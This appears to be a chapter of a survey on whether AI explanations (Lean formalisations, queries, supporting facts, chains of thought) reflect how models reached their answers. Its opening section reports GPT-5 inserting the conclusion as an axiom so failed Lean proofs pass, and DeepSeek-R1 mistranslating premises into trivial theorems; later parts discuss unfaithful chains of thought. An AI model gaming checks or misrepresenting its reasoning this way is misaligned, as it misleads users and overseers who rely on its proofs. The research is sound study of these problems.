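Translating a question and its premises into a formal language, or formalisation, would be riskier still if models learned to mistranslate them so that a proof succeeds. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this in the 2025 models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small, trusted program checks step by step.

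One of their sample problems states that the cat is blue and that anyone who is blue is nice, and asks whether the cat is nice. In Lean, the main lines are:

```
axiom T1 : Blue Cat
axiom R1 : ∀ x : obj, Blue x → Nice x
theorem cat_nice : Nice Cat := R1 Cat T1
```

The axioms are the premises, which Lean accepts without proof. The last line states the conclusion and proves it by applying the rule R1 to the cat. But Lean would accept this version just as readily:

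```
axiom h : Nice Cat
theorem cat_nice : Nice Cat := h
```

This proof is valid because a statement follows from itself, but it is worthless as an answer because it assumes what it was supposed to show. Lean can't detect this problem because it never receives the English text.

Kim and colleagues count an error as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, regardless of the model's intentions. They gave the models 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, and ran each test three times. When Lean rejected a model's code, the model could revise it up to three times.

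In most of the tests, the model wrote the axioms, conclusion and proof in a single pass. In one version, it could answer "true", "false" or "uncertain". In another, it was given an answer and had to try to prove it or report failure, and each problem appeared once with "true" as the given answer and once with "false". A third version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in these single-pass tests. When free to choose, the models answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and their "true" and "false" answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. When told to prove a particular answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases instead of forcing a proof. Claude Opus 4.5, used as a judge, examined 124 wrong answers from the single-pass tests and judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from faithful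 premises can reach a wrong answer only if the premises contradict each other or the expected answer is wrong. The researchers found both faults in FOLIO, but some of the judge's verdicts may also have been mistaken. The hint raised the share of unfaithful translations among the examined errors from 16% to 35%, but these shares represent only 12 and 17 cases.

Kim and colleagues also tested formalisation and proving as separate stages. In the first, the model wrote the axioms and the conclusion, with a placeholder for the proof. In the second, it received this text along with the original problem and had to supply the proof without changing anything else. On FOLIO, the share of GPT-5's definite answers that were right fell from 93.8% to 70.5%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 93.9% to 78.2%, even though the separation might be expected to make cheating harder.

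GPT-5 often ignored the instruction and added axioms, which it did in 107 of 909 attempts. Kim and colleagues set aside two cases because the problems were faulty, and the judge sorted the other 105:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge not in the premises | 17 |
| A statement with no apparent basis | 13 |
| A statement that made the axioms contradictory | 12 |
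| Something else unfaithful | 2 |
| A faithful addition | 2 |

More than half of the additions assumed the conclusion. The contradictions are just as damaging, because any statement follows from contradictory axioms. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the 17 additions of common knowledge are less clear-cut. Valentino and colleagues would have put many such explanations in the "missing plausible premise" class and might have accepted them with the extra premise. But adding a premise changes what is being tested when the test is whether a conclusion follows from the stated premises alone.

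GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly as a last resort. On 73 of the 88 problems where it added axioms, it did so in only some runs, and the runs with added axioms took more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31). The set-up may have encouraged this, because a model that found a bad translation in the second stage could not go back and correct it.

DeepSeek-R1 altered axioms in only two cases. Its errors came from mistranslating premises in the first stage. One FOLIO problem illustrates the difference between the two models. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics.

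GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, as a statement about a place. When it couldn't prove the conclusion, it added the conclusion as an axiom, and Lean accepted the resulting proof. But GPT-5 answered "uncertain" because the added axiom wasn't legitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had written in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. It got credit for answering "true", the expected answer, and GPT-5 got none.

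Winning the most medals in Tokyo doesn't strictly imply winning the most at the latest Games, because Tokyo also hosted the Olympics in 1964. GPT-5's translation leaves this missing link open for the reader to question, whereas DeepSeek-R1's hides it.

A short program can catch GPT-5's fault by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage and rejecting any proof that depends on a new one. This comparison can't reveal a mistranslated premise, because the formal text is consistent throughout. The judge model missed DeepSeek-R1's treatment of the Tokyo premise, as well as a single-pass case in which DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

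These misses also limit the reassuring result. The tests mainly flagged wrong answers, contradictory pairs of proofs and altered axioms, so a mistranslation that led to the right answer could easily go undetected. The finding is best read as showing that these two models rarely forced a proof in a detectable way, not that their single-pass translations were nearly always faithful. Checking a proof confirms that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but a person still has to read the axioms alongside the English text to judge whether they mean the same thing.

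### Provenance: from a query back to its facts

A logic program already contains the supporting facts for its answer. A database query such as "find the father's date of birth" doesn't specify which rows to use, so the supporting facts have to be recovered. They can be calculated using provenance, the database's record of where a result came from.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, worked out the standard method. Suppose a database has one record of Erik Watts's father and two records of Bill Watts's birth date, from different sources. Each record gets a label:

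| Label | Record |
|---|---|
| x₁ | Bill Watts is the father of Erik Watts |
| x₂ | Bill Watts was born on May 5, 1939 (source A) |
| x₃ | Bill Watts was born on May 5, 1939 (source B) |

As the database runs the query, it combines the labels along with the data. When a step uses two records together, it multiplies their labels. When it can reach the same result in more than one way, it adds them. The query joins the father record to each birth record and then merges the two identical dates, so the answer carries the label

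x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃.

Each term is a set of facts that suffices for the answer. One contains the father record and source A, and the other contains the father record and source B. The father record (x₁) appears in both terms, so the answer requires it, but only one of the two sources for the date is needed. A flat list of the three supporting facts would not show these dependencies.

In longer queries, the terms can have exponents and coefficients. For example, 2r² means there are two ways to get the answer, each using record r twice. In a logic program, the answer's label is a sum with one term for each proof, and each term is the product of the facts used in that proof.

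The label can also answer other questions about the result if we give "times" and "plus" suitable meanings. Grädel and Tannen (2019), in *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games*, describe the general pattern as joint use and alternative use of information. With some invented values for the three records:

| Question | Joint use | Alternatives | x₁, x₂, x₃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer hold without source A? | and | or | true, false, true | true |
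| How many proofs are there? | multiply | add | 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| How much confidence does the best proof deserve? | multiply | take the larger | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.72 |
| What is the cheapest proof, if each record has a price? | add | take the smaller | 3, 5, 1 | 4 |

If 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 are the independent probabilities that each record is correct, putting them straight into the formula gives 0.72 + 0.54 = 1.26. This exceeds 1 because the sum counts twice the cases in which both proofs hold. The probability that at least one proof holds is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.83.

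Green and colleagues give an example in which the list of contributing records is the same for two answers and yet their reliability differs. Both answers come from one query on a small table, and both draw on records r and s. Their labels are

- first answer: 2r² + rs
- second answer: 2s² + rs

If record r turns out to be false, we can set r to 0. The first label then becomes 0, so its answer has no remaining support, while the second becomes 2s², so its answer can still be derived from s alone. If both answers were labelled only "based on r and s", a reader could not see this difference.

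Query provenance works because every database operation has an exact definition, which determines how to combine the labels. The steps a language model takes to produce a date from three passages have no such definition.

The original method also does not cover answers that depend on a missing fact. The program about the candle on the Moon returned False because oxygen was not in the list of things on the Moon's surface, and a missing fact has no label. Grädel and Tannen therefore give each possible fact two labels, one for its presence and one for its absence. The product of the two is 0, since no proof can rely on a fact being both present and absent.

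### Output cells and execution cells

Labels such as x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃ are precise but unfriendly. Berant and colleagues used a simpler kind of provenance for the highlights in their tables, with three levels that each contain the one before:

- **Output cells** hold the values that the query returns or uses to calculate its final result.
- **Execution cells** also include those that any part of the query picked out along the way.
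- **Column cells** also include everything else in the columns that the query draws on.

Take their question "Greece held its last Olympics in what year?" and the Olympics table from earlier. A system has to find the right rows before it can choose the last year. It could look for Greece in the Country column or for Athens in the City column:

```
R[Year].Country.Greece
R[Year].City.Athens
```

Both queries return 1896 and 2004, and taking the larger of the two gives the correct answer either way. Their provenance, before that last step, is:

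| | Query on Country | Query on City |
|---|---|---|
| Output cells | 1896 and 2004 | 1896 and 2004 |
| Execution cells | The same, plus both "Greece" cells | The same, plus both "Athens" cells |
| Column cells | All of Year and Country | All of Year and City |

Both queries produce the same output cells, so a user can only tell which one ran from the execution cells. If "Athens" is highlighted when the question was about Greece, an attentive user can see that the system substituted a city for a country. The substitution doesn't change the answer in this table because Athens is the only Greek city to have hosted the Games. If Thessaloniki later hosted them and someone added the row, the first query would return the new year and the second would still return 2004.

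The City query's cells are decent evidence for the answer, because a row that lists 2004, Greece and Athens supports it whichever column the query used. The error is in the program, and readers can see it only in a view that shows some of what the program did.

### Why the facts do not determine the program

Given a database and a program that queries it, a machine can work out the supporting facts. It can't determine the program from those facts alone, because many programs can have the same supporting facts.

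Fan, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations*, give an example in which a user wanted all the flight numbers for a type of aircraft, the Airbus A340-300, and the system answered "2". Tracing the provenance of that answer leads to two rows:

| Flight number | Aircraft | Origin | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Airbus A340-300 | Los Angeles | Sydney |
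| 13 | Airbus A340-300 | Los Angeles | Chicago |

Both rows are relevant and correct, but they don't show where the 2 came from. It could be the number of flights or the number of different destinations. Another program could get a different answer from the same rows, for example 1 if it counted the different origins. The query counted the flights when it should have listed them, so the answer should have been 7 and 13.

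Fan and colleagues therefore attach the meaning of each part of the query to the rows. Their system, CycleSQL, marks the aircraft column as a filter and the whole table as something to count, then uses these labels to produce an explanation ending in "there are 2 flights in total". A second model compares the explanation with the question. If they don't match, as here, the system tries another query. This raised one translation model's accuracy on the Spider benchmark's test set by 3.2 points, to 81.6%.

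An explanation can also follow the wording of the user's question. In *Explaining Natural Language Query Results*, Deutch, Frost and Gilad (2020) use the example of a request for the organisations of authors who published in database conferences after 2005. Their system records which words of the question became which parts of the query, then replaces those words with values from the matching rows. The resulting sentence states that TAU is the organisation of Tova M., who published a paper at SIGMOD in 2014. A user can see from this that 2014 is the year of the paper, whereas a list of organisations would look just as plausible if the system had misread "after 2005" as the date when the conference began.

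TAU has five such proofs in the small example, and five nearly identical sentences would be tedious to read. The system shortens them by factoring out what they share, just as x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃ equals x₁·(x₂ + x₃). For the Watts question, the factored form would correspond to a sentence that names the father once and gives both sources for his date of birth.

Facts narrow down the possible programs, though rarely to just one. In *Query By Provenance*, Deutch and Gilad (2016) turned this into a method for people who can't write queries. Their example is a traveller planning a trip through five South American countries, with Bolivia third and Argentina fourth. She has a table of border crossings and knows two suitable pairs of end-points, Argentina–Brazil and Peru–Paraguay. Those pairs alone reveal almost nothing about what she wants, because both are also in the table as direct crossings and a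 query that just copies the table would return them.

Suppose she also selects the crossings in the second trip: Peru to Colombia, Colombia to Bolivia, Bolivia to Argentina, and Argentina to Paraguay. This rules out the copying query, which would have used only the direct crossing from Peru to Paraguay. In tests on film data, the system could typically infer the user's intended query from up to four examples with such explanations.

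Some ambiguity always remains, however. If the record lists only which facts each proof used, and not how many times, infinitely many queries can produce the same record. Even the full labels leave out the order of the steps, because r·s equals s·r. For example, a trip from Bolivia to Argentina and back, then to Brazil and back, has the same label as one that visits Brazil first, because both make the same four crossings.

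## What each kind shows about the model's own computation

It is tempting to read an executable program as a record of how the model reasoned. The argument goes like this:

1. The answer is the program's output.
2. So the program caused the answer.
3. So the program shows how the model reasoned.

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) relies on the first two steps when it calls its system "faithful-by-construction". Because a solver computes the answer from the reasoning steps that the model wrote, those steps can't be an explanation added to an answer produced some other way.

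The program causes the answer of the pipeline, meaning the model and the solver together, as long as the system reports what the solver returned. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) points out that researchers studying systems such as Logic-LM have assumed accurate reporting without measuring it. If the solver returns "uncertain" and the component that words the reply changes this to "true", the program did not cause the answer.

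The model translates the question into a program before the solver starts, so running the program doesn't show why the model wrote that program and not another. The program can therefore be faithful to the pipeline, because the answer came from running it, without being faithful to the model's own computation. Penn ASSET's *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a University of Pennsylvania summary of Lyu and colleagues' project, lists making the translation stage more interpretable as an open challenge.

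### A model that already knows the answer

Suppose we give two models the Olympics table and ask what year Greece last held the Games. The first model translates the question phrase by phrase. The second learned the answer, 2004, in training and looks for a query that returns 2004. Both write the same query as before, which returns the year in the lowest row for Greece.

The interpreter runs the query in the same way for both models, so the query describes the pipeline equally well for both. But it accurately describes only the first model's reasoning. The second model settled on an answer first and then wrote a query to produce it, as a model that post-rationalises finds a citation for an answer it has already chosen.

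We can't tell the two models apart by running the query on new data, because both wrote the same one. We would have to change the table before the models write anything. Suppose the altered table lists Greece as the host in 2008 and China in 2004. The first model would write the same query and get 2008. The second would need a different query to get 2004, such as one that filters for China.

Sometimes the program itself shows that the model wrote in the answer instead of deriving it, as with the program that returned 6 as a least common multiple without calculating it, and GPT-5's habit of adding the conclusion as an axiom when a proof failed. But a well-formed query contains no such sign.

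The claim that the program caused the answer is also weaker if the model can keep rewriting the program until its output matches the answer the model predicted. The final version did produce the answer the user sees, but if it had returned something else, the model would have replaced it, and the user would have received the same answer from a different program.

### The same argument for supporting facts

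The parallel argument for a knowledge-based explanation is:

1. The facts support the answer.
2. So the facts caused the answer.
3. So the facts show how the model reasoned.

The two sentences about Erik and Bill Watts support the date whether or not the model used them, so their support is not evidence that they caused the model's answer.

Designers can supply the missing causal step by splitting the system into two components. The first selects the facts, and the second receives only the question and those facts. If the first passes on only the two Watts sentences, the second can't copy the date from any other paragraph.

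The restriction makes it more likely that the selected facts caused the answer, but doesn't guarantee it. If the second component is a language model, it may have stored the date and not use the sentences. The selector may also have determined the answer first and passed on only a sentence that contains it. Even when both components work as intended, the selected facts don't show how the selector found them or how the second component combined them.

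Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define what an explanation would need in order to carry the whole route from question to answer. They write about chains of thought, but the definitions suit selected facts as well. If P is the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the answer, the requirements are:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. Someone who has only the reasoning would be in little doubt about the answer.
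- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once we have the reasoning, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The Watts sentences are sufficient. They are not complete if the model took the date from a third paragraph, because that paragraph influenced the answer without appearing in the explanation. They are not necessary if the model would have given the stored date whatever they contained, and testing this requires an experiment.

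### Editing the intermediate step

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran such an experiment on 12 open models. Each model had to write a structured intermediate step before its decision, such as a checklist for grading a chemistry answer. The researchers chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate step into the decision. For the checklist, the rule adds up the points for each item. The procedure was:

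1. The model writes its checklist and its grade.
2. A program checks whether the grade is the one that the checklist implies.
3. The researchers change an item in the checklist, which changes the implied grade. They leave the student's answer as it was.
4. The model gives a grade again, with the edited checklist in its input.
5. The program checks whether the new grade matches the edited checklist.

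The table gives the results for Qwen-3 32B, in percent of cases.

| What the model writes first | Decision matches it | Still matches after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist for grading a chemistry answer | 85 | 75 |
| Yes-or-no answers to questions about a claim | 85 | 50 |
| Query that tests a statement against a table | 57 | 47 |
| Values of the variables as a short program runs | 66 | 24 |

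The last column counts only cases that matched both before and after the edit. For the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, the figures in the bottom row were 74% and 16%.

The models there probably worked out the answer from the code and ignored the edited line. Suppose a function doubles its input and adds 1, and the input is 3. The model writes that the doubled value is 6 and the output is 7. The researchers change the 6 to 8, which implies an output of 9, but a model that can read the function may calculate 7 again. Larger Qwen models ignored these edits more often, which fits this account because they are better at working out the result directly. On the chemistry task, where the points on the checklist determine the grade, the strongest models followed most edits.

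Ignoring a false line is sensible if the aim is to get the function's output right, but it means the written values did not determine the answer. Somov and colleagues also found that models were generally better at following edits that spoiled a correct intermediate step than edits that repaired a wrong one. This matters because a doctor or teacher who edits a checklist is usually trying to repair it.

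The researchers then had a tool apply the rule. The model only had to pass the checklist or query to the tool, and the tool's output became the decision. In most combinations of model and task, the gap between the two measures fell below 3 percentage points. Part of the original gap came from models being bad at applying the rule, for example at adding up points, which the tool now did for them. For the function outputs, the tool also prevented models from taking the shortcut of calculating the result from the code.

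With the tool, the pipeline follows the edited checklist almost perfectly, but the model has only learned to copy a list into a tool call. Somov and colleagues make this point and tried two ways of changing the model's own behaviour. Telling the model to treat the edited structure as the ultimate truth had mixed effects. For Qwen-3 8B, it raised the stricter score from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training the model to prefer replies that follow the edit worked better on chemistry grading, raising the score to 73%. On fact-checking, such training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the score for following edits at 29%. A model can therefore become much more accurate, and more consistent with its own checklist, without depending on it any more than before.

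These models had their built-in reasoning mode switched off, and the tests did not include the leading commercial models.

### Finding a bridge entity inside a network

A model may also answer a multi-hop question without writing any steps. Researchers then have to examine the network to find out whether it identifies Bill Watts before it reaches the date. Most language models process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every word or part of a word has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input.

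One technique is probing, in which researchers record the model's hidden states for many questions and train a simple classifier to predict the bridge entity from them. If the classifier can identify "Bill Watts" from the hidden states, the information is present, but the model may not use it to produce the answer.

The other technique is causal intervention, which changes the hidden state and measures the effect on the answer. A common form, activation patching, works like this:

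1. Run the model on the question and record the probability it gives to the right answer.
2. Run it on a second question with a different bridge entity, such as one about another wrestler's father, and save a hidden state.
3. Run the first question again, but replace the hidden state at the same layer and position with the saved one.
4. Subtract the new probability of the right answer from the original one.

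A large drop shows that the model relied on what the researchers replaced.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, used both techniques on small models they had trained from scratch on facts about invented people. For a typical question, the model had to name the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of some person. The network whose internals they examined answered these four-step questions very accurately. At the last position before the answer, a probe could identify all the people along the chain, whereas guessing would be right 1% of the time.

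The interventions showed that the network used this information in the order of the chain. Replacing the first person had the strongest effect in the first layer and little effect later. Replacing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and replacing later people mattered in deeper layers. A chain such as "A's instructor is B, B's advisor is C" describes the internal steps of these models well.

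Yao and colleagues also proved that some such growth in depth is unavoidable. For a network with L layers, H attention heads, d numbers in each hidden state and p bits of precision for each number, they showed that there are sets of relations for which answering a k-step question requires

L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question is about. The bound shows that the required depth grows with the number of steps if everything else stays fixed, but it is very loose. With 768 numbers per hidden state, 12 heads and 16 bits, the right-hand side for four steps is about 0.000003, so the bound doesn't explain why the trained network used several layers.

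Learning to chain facts internally also required a lot of training data. On the larger of two collections, three-step questions required about 10 times as many training questions as two-step ones, and four-step questions required 100 times as many. Training on easier questions first reduced the four-step figure from 100 times to 5 times. A model trained on ordinary text may have been trained on far fewer examples of any particular combination of relations, so we can't assume it works the same way.

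### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) provides some evidence of internal chains in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers at Anthropic traced how the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features representing Texas that helped produce the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

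This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because the answer changed to the one that the chain predicts. But the tracing also showed a connection from Dallas to Austin that did not pass through Texas, so the chain "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" describes only part of what the model did.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

The order does not always hold on longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on questions that required up to four facts. The study included only questions that the model had answered correctly and whose separate facts it could also recall.

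They read each hidden state without training a classifier, by inserting it into a different prompt that lists names with short descriptions and letting the model continue the text. If the model wrote about a certain person or place, the researchers counted that entity as readable from the hidden state. The table shows the average earliest layer at which they could read each of two entities in Llama 3: the first bridge entity, read at the name in the question, and the answer, read at the question's last position.

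| Facts needed | First bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In questions that need two facts, the bridge entity appears well before the answer, as a step-by-step account predicts, but in questions that need four, the answer appears first. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They suggest that the early layers retrieve many things associated with the question's wording, including likely answers, and that deeper layers then extract the one that fits. On this view, step-by-step order is only the most common pattern in simple questions.

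Early recall also seemed to influence the answer. Disturbing the early layers at the end of the question reduced GPT-J's confidence in the right answer more than disturbing them at the name did, and the effect grew with the number of facts. In Llama 3, the stronger model, disturbances at the end of the question had much less effect. So an answer that is readable early doesn't necessarily determine the output.

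The layer numbers also warrant caution because the method is noisy in early layers, and some answers may be readable early only because they are common guesses. Liu and colleagues filtered out text that looked like noise and still found the inversion for Llama 3's four-fact questions. The result is good evidence against assuming that every correct multi-hop answer comes from an orderly internal chain, but it doesn't show that the model skipped the bridge entities.

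### A bridge entity that the model cannot use

A network can also compute the bridge entity and then fail to use it. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer networks on artificial facts divided into two groups. The networks learned every fact on its own, but the two-hop questions in their training combined only facts from the first group.

After enough training, the networks could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from the first group, whichever group the first fact came from. When the second fact came from the other group, accuracy stayed near chance, although the networks had learned both facts.

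In the Watts question, the network would have learned that Erik's father is Bill Watts and that Bill Watts was born in 1939. It would also form a representation of Bill Watts when asked about Erik's father. But it would never have been trained to retrieve his birth date as the second step in answering a question.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the different roles of the lower and upper layers. When the network answers a direct question about Bill Watts, the lower layers find the date and the upper layers only turn it into output. In the two-hop question, the lower layers are used to find Bill Watts, so the upper layers have to look up his birthday, which they never learned to do for this fact. The researchers tested this by training only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as hidden states, and accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. Passing the hidden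 states through the same layers a second time also solved the problem, because the layers that can look up facts were used again.

A successful probe would therefore be misleading here. It would find Bill Watts in the hidden states, and a reader might take that as proof that the network followed the whole chain, even though it stopped halfway.

An inference chain matches the model's internal steps if the network represents each intermediate result, if changing one of them changes the answer as the chain predicts, and if no other route contributes much to the answer. Yao and colleagues' trained networks come close to meeting these conditions. Claude's answer about Dallas meets the first two, but there was also a second route to the answer. The results for four-fact questions in Llama 3 give little reason to expect an orderly match. All of these studies concern lookups of people, places and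 similar entities, so they don't show whether a model that explains why rubbed sticks get warm applies anything like the general rule that friction raises temperature.

### A model's simulated search and Prolog's

When a model writes its steps down, researchers can compare them with those of a real program. *FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) does this with Prolog. It has a language model write a plan, then a Prolog program, and then a simulated trace of the search Prolog would carry out. The model then uses this trace to answer, so the program doesn't have to run.

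The designers wanted to handle questions that are hard to express in strict rules, such as whether all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good. In the simulated search, the model can fill in common knowledge that the program lacks. For the four models tested, which date from 2022 to 2024, an average of 67% of the programs could run in real Prolog. Running them gave the right answer in only 47% of cases on average.

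To measure faithfulness, Arakelyan and colleagues ran the programs that worked and compared Prolog's actual search with the simulated one, line by line. The score depends on how much text the two searches share in the same order. Models with higher scores also tended to answer more questions correctly. The researchers also looked for facts or relations that appeared in the search but not in the program, and for ones in the program that the search never used. In traces that led to right answers, 37.9% of relations appeared in both program and search, compared with 29.3% for wrong answers. The search left 4.1% of the program's relations unused for right answers and 7.7% for wrong ones.

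This score measures how well a model imitates Prolog. The model wrote both the program and the trace, and it could write a perfect trace and still get its answer another way. The score's correlation with accuracy doesn't show that the model used the trace to answer, because a more capable model would probably be better at both tasks. A perfect match isn't desirable for questions like the aloe vera one, where the model is supposed to go beyond the program.

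Another of their experiments is better evidence that the text mattered. When three of the models answered straight after writing the plan, without a program or a trace, their average accuracy on three question sets fell from 61.1% to 49.9%. The experiment doesn't show which parts of the program or trace the models used.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two standards for judging these chains. A chain is consistent if each written step is the right one, given the question. It meets the stricter standard if the later steps also change when someone alters an earlier one. For the Watts question, a model could write a consistent chain even if it had the date from the start. To test the stricter standard, we could replace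 "Bill Watts" in the model's reasoning with another wrestler's name and see whether the model gives that man's birthday.

Researchers have applied the stricter standard in several ways. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly changes the numbers in a step, then cuts the reasoning off and adds "The final result is" to make the model answer at once. It runs this test both with the earlier steps intact and with their numbers changed too. Testing both ways helps when two steps contain the same information, because a model could ignore a change to one by relying on the other.

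Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked how probable the model's final answer was after each reasoning step. The probability usually jumped to a high and stable level, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The steps after that point made no difference to the answer. Stopping the model there shortened its reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. A long check at the end of a chain of thought may therefore have had no effect on the answer, even though some of the earlier steps did.

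How much the steps matter also depends on the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared ordinary questions with questions that contained a cue, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. Most responses to the ordinary questions had at least one step with a lasting effect on which answer the model was heading towards. Most responses to the cued questions had no such step, plausibly because the cue had already settled the answer. Even so, models that went wrong were rarely committed to the wrong answer from the start. They were in 1% to 3% of wrong responses for models without a separate thinking phase, and in 12.4% for the one model that had it.

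Jia and colleagues tested their measures with similar hints, using difficult science questions for which adding a hint had changed the model's answer. According to a panel of other models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. A measure of how strongly the answer responds to small changes in the reasoning ranked the two models in the same order. A measure that hid the reasoning from the model and recorded how much the answer shifted reversed the order, so even a test that seems to check directly whether the answer depends on the reasoning can mislead.

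*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) identifies another problem with tests that corrupt a finished chain. They can make a step look useless because the chain states the answer elsewhere. Suppose a model solves the bakery problem by writing that 93 + 39 = 132, that 200 − 132 + 6 = 74, and that the answer is 74. A researcher changes 132 to 142, leaves the last sentence alone and asks for the answer. If the model replies "74", it may have copied the last sentence, and it might still have used 132 when it first solved the problem.

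Reading the chain can't replace these experiments. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. They judged 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers, or 23%, to be unfaithful. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the experts couldn't observe what the models computed, so they looked for signs such as skipped steps. A model may leave out a step that it carried out internally, or write a complete chain that it never used. The experts agreed closely after discussion, which shows that people can recognise the signs but doesn't show that the signs reveal the model's reasoning.

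Some evidence suggests that different measures capture something in common. Some measures involve changing the written text, and others involve changing the model's weights. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained models to do better on the first type and found that their scores on the second type improved in 40 of 48 comparisons. The size of the improvement varied widely, so a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

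### When a faithful pipeline is enough

One could reply that most users don't need to know how the model reasoned. A tax inspector who checks a return wants to see the figures and the calculation, and if both are right, it doesn't matter what the accountant was thinking. Similarly, the model that started from 2004 and searched for a matching query still produced one with the same meaning as the question. Anyone can check the table, run the query and accept the answer.

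This reply is convincing when the aim is to audit a single answer. If the system reports exactly what the interpreter returned, and the auditor confirms that the program fits the question and the data are correct, the answer is just as well supported even if the model guessed it in advance. Somov and colleagues' results also favour this approach where people need to overrule a model. If a teacher's correction to a checklist must change the grade, having a tool add up the points is safer than hoping the model will take the correction into account.

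Auditing supporting facts requires even less of the system, because facts can justify an answer without having caused it.

The reply is weaker when several programs would be reasonable. Suppose a company pays its five employees 30,000, 30,000, 35,000, 40,000 and 165,000 dollars. A user remarks that pay there is high and asks for the typical salary. The mean is 60,000 and the median is 35,000. The model writes a program for the mean, perhaps because of the remark. An auditor may find nothing wrong, because the data are correct, the program runs, and "typical" could refer to either figure. To find out whether the remark influenced the choice, someone would have to ask the question many times with and without it and compare the programs.

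## Whether people can check answers with them

An auditor can catch a wrong answer only if the explanation lets them see that the answer is wrong. Plausibility doesn't help with this and may make errors harder to catch. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not its answer was right.

Studies of how well people check answers measure some or all of these outcomes:

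- **Error detection** is how often people correctly judge an answer or a worked solution to be right or wrong. The mistakes they make are either over-reliance (accepting something wrong) or false alarms (rejecting something right).
- **Error location** is how often people can point to the step that went wrong.
- **Time** is how long the check takes.
- **Trust** is how far people say they would rely on the answer or its explanation.
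- **Preference** is which kind of explanation they say they like best.

A single score for error detection can mislead because it depends on how many answers are wrong. If seven answers out of ten are right, someone who accepts them all scores 70% without catching any errors.

### What a reader needs to know

To check supporting facts, a reader has to judge whether they are true and whether they are sufficient. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The model answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a paragraph confirming that she was in the film. The answer is wrong because Vikander is Swedish, but a reader who doesn't know this has to notice that the paragraph doesn't give her nationality.

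To check a program, a reader has to judge whether it means the same thing as the question. For the query about Greece's last Olympics, the reader must understand the query language and notice how the table is sorted, but doesn't need to know any Olympic history. The data may also be wrong, and checking it takes the same kind of knowledge as checking supporting facts. A sports historian might therefore be good at checking the data but unable to check the query.

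### Checking answers against passages

Goyal and colleagues tested how much sufficient evidence helps people check answers. They showed 95 people HotpotQA questions with answers from a version of BERT. Each person saw ten questions, seven of which the model had answered correctly. Some saw only one of the two paragraphs needed to check each answer, and others saw both.

People shown only one of the two evidence paragraphs accepted 61% of the wrong answers, and people shown both accepted 47%. Both groups accepted nearly 90% of the right ones. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference that could be due to chance, and accepting every answer would have given 70%. People shown both paragraphs were also more confident in their wrong judgements (3.89 versus 3.55 on a five-point scale). Highlighting the annotated supporting facts did not reduce over-reliance.

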